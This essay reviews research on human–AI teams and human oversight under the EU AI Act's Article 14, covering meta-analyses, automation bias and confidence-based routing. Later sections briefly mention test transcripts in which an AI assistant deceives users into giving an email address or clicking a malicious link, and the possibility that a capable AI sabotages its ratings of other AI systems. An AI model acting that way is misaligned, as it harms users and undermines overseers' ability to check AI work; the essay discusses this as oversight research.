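Here *S* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary, and *J* is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. The main baseline is the human or the AI alone, whichever did better, so a positive *g* means complementary performance. On the 2021 beer reviews, the confidence-only group scored five points above the AI, and individual scores had a standard deviation of five or six points, so *g* is roughly 0.9. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

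| Results included | Number of results | Average *g* against the better partner |
|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | 121 | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | 249 | −0.54 |
| With explanations | 142 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | −0.21 |

On average, the teams did worse than their better member but better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). The results depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people were 81% accurate at classifying birds, the AI 73% and the team 90%. When the same design was used for detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in over 95% of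 the systems Vaccaro and colleagues studied, which fits this explanation.

Vaccaro and colleagues include the 2021 experiment in this pool, naming it among the studies of online workers in their data. But elsewhere in the paper they cite it as an example of teams failing to beat people or AI alone, which is the opposite of what it found. Their negative average doesn't contradict the 2021 result. About 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance in sampling participants, so the average is weak evidence about any one design.

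Explanations made no significant difference to *g*, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give them less attention. Their evidence for this is fairly weak, because they are largely comparing different experiments, which also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. They also group maze routes with highlighted words, so benefits from one kind of explanation could cancel harm from another. Experiments like Bansal and colleagues', which randomly assign people to see explanations, give more direct evidence about the kinds they test.

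In October 2026 the same researchers published an automated update that covers only generative AI, so the 2021 experiment should fall outside it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 of them. Only 171 results included a measure of the AI alone, and for those the average *g* against the better partner was −0.35, or −0.20 without eight unusual experiments. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. As in the studies before 2021, this could mean only that people followed an AI that was better than they were. The researchers treat the finding as exploratory because they ran many comparisons without correcting for multiple testing.

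People may also need practice before explanations become useful. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded whether participants learned the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. With both explanations and feedback, the average *g* was 0.30 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, it was −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). Feedback made no clear difference without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback lets people learn which explanations to trust.

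The positive estimate rests on only 24 results, and the 2021 experiment could account for many of them. It gave feedback after every item, and its eleven groups that saw explanations would make up nearly half of the 24 if each counted as one result. Its teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone, with or without explanations. The high average may therefore partly reflect a design in which people and the AI were well matched, rather than a benefit from combining explanations with feedback. Randomly varying whether people received feedback would settle this, but none of the 74 papers did so.

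## What the evidence means for human oversight of AI

Bansal and colleagues worried about decisions that law or ethics reserves for people. If explanations only reassure a doctor into agreeing with an AI, the doctor is nominally in charge but the AI in effect makes the decision. The same could happen to a judge who reads an AI's reasons for refusing bail. The 2021 experiment did not test professionals, but the later X-ray experiment gives some cause for concern because radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

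### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union has written a similar worry into its AI Act. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include AI used in education, credit scoring and asylum cases, and AI built into products such as lifts. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

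- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of the interpretation tools available
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

Interpretation tools can make automation bias worse, as explanations did on the beer reviews and the LSAT.

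The duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation, summarised in the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, they will apply to listed uses such as education and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

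Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act's rule on automation bias because being aware of a bias does not remove it, and a provider might treat a warning in the manual as enough to comply. They think the rule should require measures that reduce the bias. The rule also places the duty on the provider, although the organisation that uses the system controls the overseers' workload, training and working conditions. A separate article requires that organisation to appoint competent, trained overseers but doesn't mention automation bias.

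A breach would be hard to prove, because one wrong decision rarely shows that an overseer was biased, and in hiring or court cases people may disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs that overseers were not paying attention.

They also point out that automation bias is the only bias the Act names, which could encourage providers to design systems that make people reject too much advice. Overruling a correct decision can also harm someone. The reanalysis of the LSAT data suggests that making people warier of all advice would achieve little, because most of the lost accuracy was discrimination loss.

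Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards under the Act should refer to current research. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best safeguard, but they doubt that lawmakers would require something so expensive.

### Sending the uncertain cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several such arrangements at Google DeepMind. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot Gemini gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

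The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. Its confidence, the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict, was fairly well calibrated.

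The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote on each sentence. Although the AI was more accurate on average, people did better when its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues therefore used confidence-based routing, accepting the AI's answer when its confidence was high and sending the remaining cases to people. This raised accuracy to 89.3%.

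Let *q* be the share of cases that go to people, and let *H*ᵩ and *A*ᵩ be the accuracy of people and of the AI on those cases. The change in overall accuracy is:

*q* × (*H*ᵩ − *A*ᵩ)

People received 280 of the 1,918 sentences (14.6%) and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those sentences, which gives an overall gain of 1.6 points. People's accuracy on the other 1,638 sentences doesn't matter, because nobody uses their answers there.

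| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Correct, roughly | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 169 | 87.7% |
| People, majority vote | 71.3% | 200 | 89.3% |
| People with search results and quotations, majority vote | 84.5% | 237 | 91.3% |

The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so they could have overstated the gain. But a range of cut-offs gave better results than the AI alone, and the same cut-off worked again with ratings from a later wave of the study. A stricter test would use new sentences.

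### Evidence without a verdict

To find out what kind of help worked best, Jain and colleagues gave different parts of the AI's output to separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help. These are individual accuracies on the 280 sentences:

| What people saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
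| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right but did serious harm when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score did not prevent the harm, and showing only the verdict and confidence score also caused overreliance. Search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong.

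This fits the idea of verifiability, since a reader can compare a quotation with the claim. The AI may also find the right source but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and then people do better when they see only the source.

The tutorial warned everyone who received AI help that the AI could make mistakes, and the display repeated the warning. People still relied on the AI too much when they saw its reasoning and verdicts. A provider could therefore make overseers aware of automation bias, as Article 14 requires, and still leave them prone to it. The experiment can't show whether overreliance would have been worse without the warnings, because every group with AI help saw them. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy, and the overreliance remained.

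### How much of the gain came from practice

The 91.3% result came from a further round open to all previous participants. The researchers compared it with the 89.3% from the first wave, when the task was new, so the two-point difference combines the effects of the evidence and of practice.

Comparing the separate groups is fairer because they worked at the same time. In that comparison, evidence raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences by six points. If majority votes improved by the same amount, overall accuracy would rise by 14.6% of six points, or about 0.9 points. That is less than half of the reported difference, although voting could make the benefit larger.

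A later wave of workers from the same pool also suggests that practice mattered. Working individually without help, they got 74.1% of the 280 sentences right, close to the 75.1% individual accuracy that underlay the earlier 91.3% result. Routing reached 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with evidence, so the benefit of evidence had almost disappeared. The fullest display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

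Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the 91.3%. They did not randomly assign people to different amounts of practice, and better workers may have been more likely to stay in the pool. Even so, help that benefits a beginner may be useless or harmful to someone more skilled. An organisation that tested its oversight arrangement once, with new staff, could misjudge how it would work a year later.

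### A harder test across nine sources

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether the gains extend beyond fact-checking. Jain directed this project too, so it is not fully independent. The researchers collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including questions about long stories, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone. The AI, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, got 98.3% right on one set of factual questions, so the researchers left that set out of the routing tests. They used 40% of the rest to choose the cut-offs and the other 952 items to measure accuracy.

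On those 952 items, the AI scored 68.9% and the majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The best routing methods scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four items, better than the AI alone. The study was much too small to distinguish such a gain from chance.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing would have added only about nine percentage points. The AI's confidence also did little to identify those items. On the 122 test items where the AI was least confident, people's majority vote was correct 35.2% of the time and the AI 37.7%. In the fact-checking study, people had been almost 11 points better than the AI on the uncertain cases. The formula gives no gain when people are no better than the AI on the cases they receive. The clearest gain from routing to unassisted people came on questions that required a web search, where accuracy rose from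 86.7% to 88.3%. This gain is about the same size as the first one Jain and colleagues found, but it amounts to three questions out of 180.

On the deception transcripts, a wrong verdict was about as likely as a right one to come with high confidence, and no recalibration can fix that. But people and the AI caught different things. In one set of transcripts, people noticed when an assistant was steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed suspicious links. Routing cases to people or the AI by type of threat instead of confidence might therefore help here, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

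They tested two kinds of help on the low-confidence items. In one, the AI broke each question into smaller ones and sent people only those it was unsure about. This failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. In one conversation, an assistant tried to get someone to click a malicious link. The AI turned this into ten questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An overseer who sees only the questions an AI has chosen may never see the one that would reveal a problem.

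The other kind of help showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%, or four items. Individual accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant. People adopted a suggestion in 61% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

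People accepted many wrong answers, which Xu and colleagues call overreliance. The display mainly failed to help them on those items, where they most needed help, but there is no sign that it made them less accurate than they would have been alone.

This result looks better than Explain-Top-2's, which also showed the case for two answers and made people slightly less accurate on beer reviews, but the baselines differed. The 2021 baseline group already saw the AI's answer and confidence. Xu and colleagues' baseline group saw nothing from the AI, so their gain includes the benefit of seeing the answers. A beer review also has only two possible answers, so showing both rules nothing out, while two suggestions for an open question narrow the search greatly.

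Jain and colleagues tested a closer parallel, a display that argued both that a sentence was accurate and that it was inaccurate. The display did not cause overreliance, but people who used it scored 64.9%, no better than the 67.3% scored by people without help. Arguments for both sides may make people less trusting without helping them decide which side is right.

### What oversight is for

Some people conclude from evidence like this that a human who cannot catch an AI's errors is no safeguard. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the problem grows as AI improves, because people trust accurate systems and are then less likely to notice when they fail. According to the post, Article 14 of the Act does not seriously address this. A person who approves everything may even make matters worse if others take fewer precautions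 because they believe someone is checking.

Jain and colleagues also see little reason to keep people involved in most decisions if AI alone consistently does better than the human–AI team. They describe complementarity as a requirement for effective oversight under Article 14, but Article 14 doesn't mention it, and its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer who introduced several trivial errors but stopped one disastrous decision could serve that aim while lowering average accuracy.

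Others value oversight for reasons that have little to do with accuracy on single cases. One is accountability, since a person who makes the final decision can be asked to justify it. Another is that some questions depend on what people want. Jain and colleagues expect human oversight to remain critical, partly because people are by definition better judges of human preferences than AI. They also argue that AI is unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them, and that a capable AI might sabotage its ratings of other AI systems, which is a reason not to leave all the checking to machines.

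People can also audit a whole model instead of checking its answers one by one. Bansal and colleagues cite a medical model whose general rules people could inspect. Doctors saw that it counted a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia and suspected that it had learned a false pattern. Someone checking one patient at a time could easily have missed this.

In the experiments, people judged single cases with known answers and were scored on how many they got right, which tests none of these purposes. The results are therefore evidence against relying on a person to catch errors case by case, but they provide little evidence about audits or about decisions that depend on values.

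The case for accountability is more vulnerable to this evidence, because it is unfair to blame someone for a decision they could not properly judge. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a ruling by the EU's highest court on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Under that ruling, a lending decision can count as automated even if a person had the power to decide, provided that the machine's score was decisive. They conclude that a company could comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

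Having people check every case becomes harder to justify as AI outperforms them on more tasks. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that where the AI was better than the human, teams did worse on average than the AI alone. Their October 2026 update on generative AI also found that teams did worse on average than the better partner alone. In the routing formula, a better AI will usually leave fewer uncertain cases and a smaller human advantage on them. Jain and Xu measured gains with an older model and a small one, so the same workers would probably add less to today's best systems on the same tasks.

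The value of human checking will also become harder to measure. Jain and colleagues could calculate the gains only because trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct answers. They warn that once AI judgments are as good as experts', researchers will need another way to determine which answers are correct.
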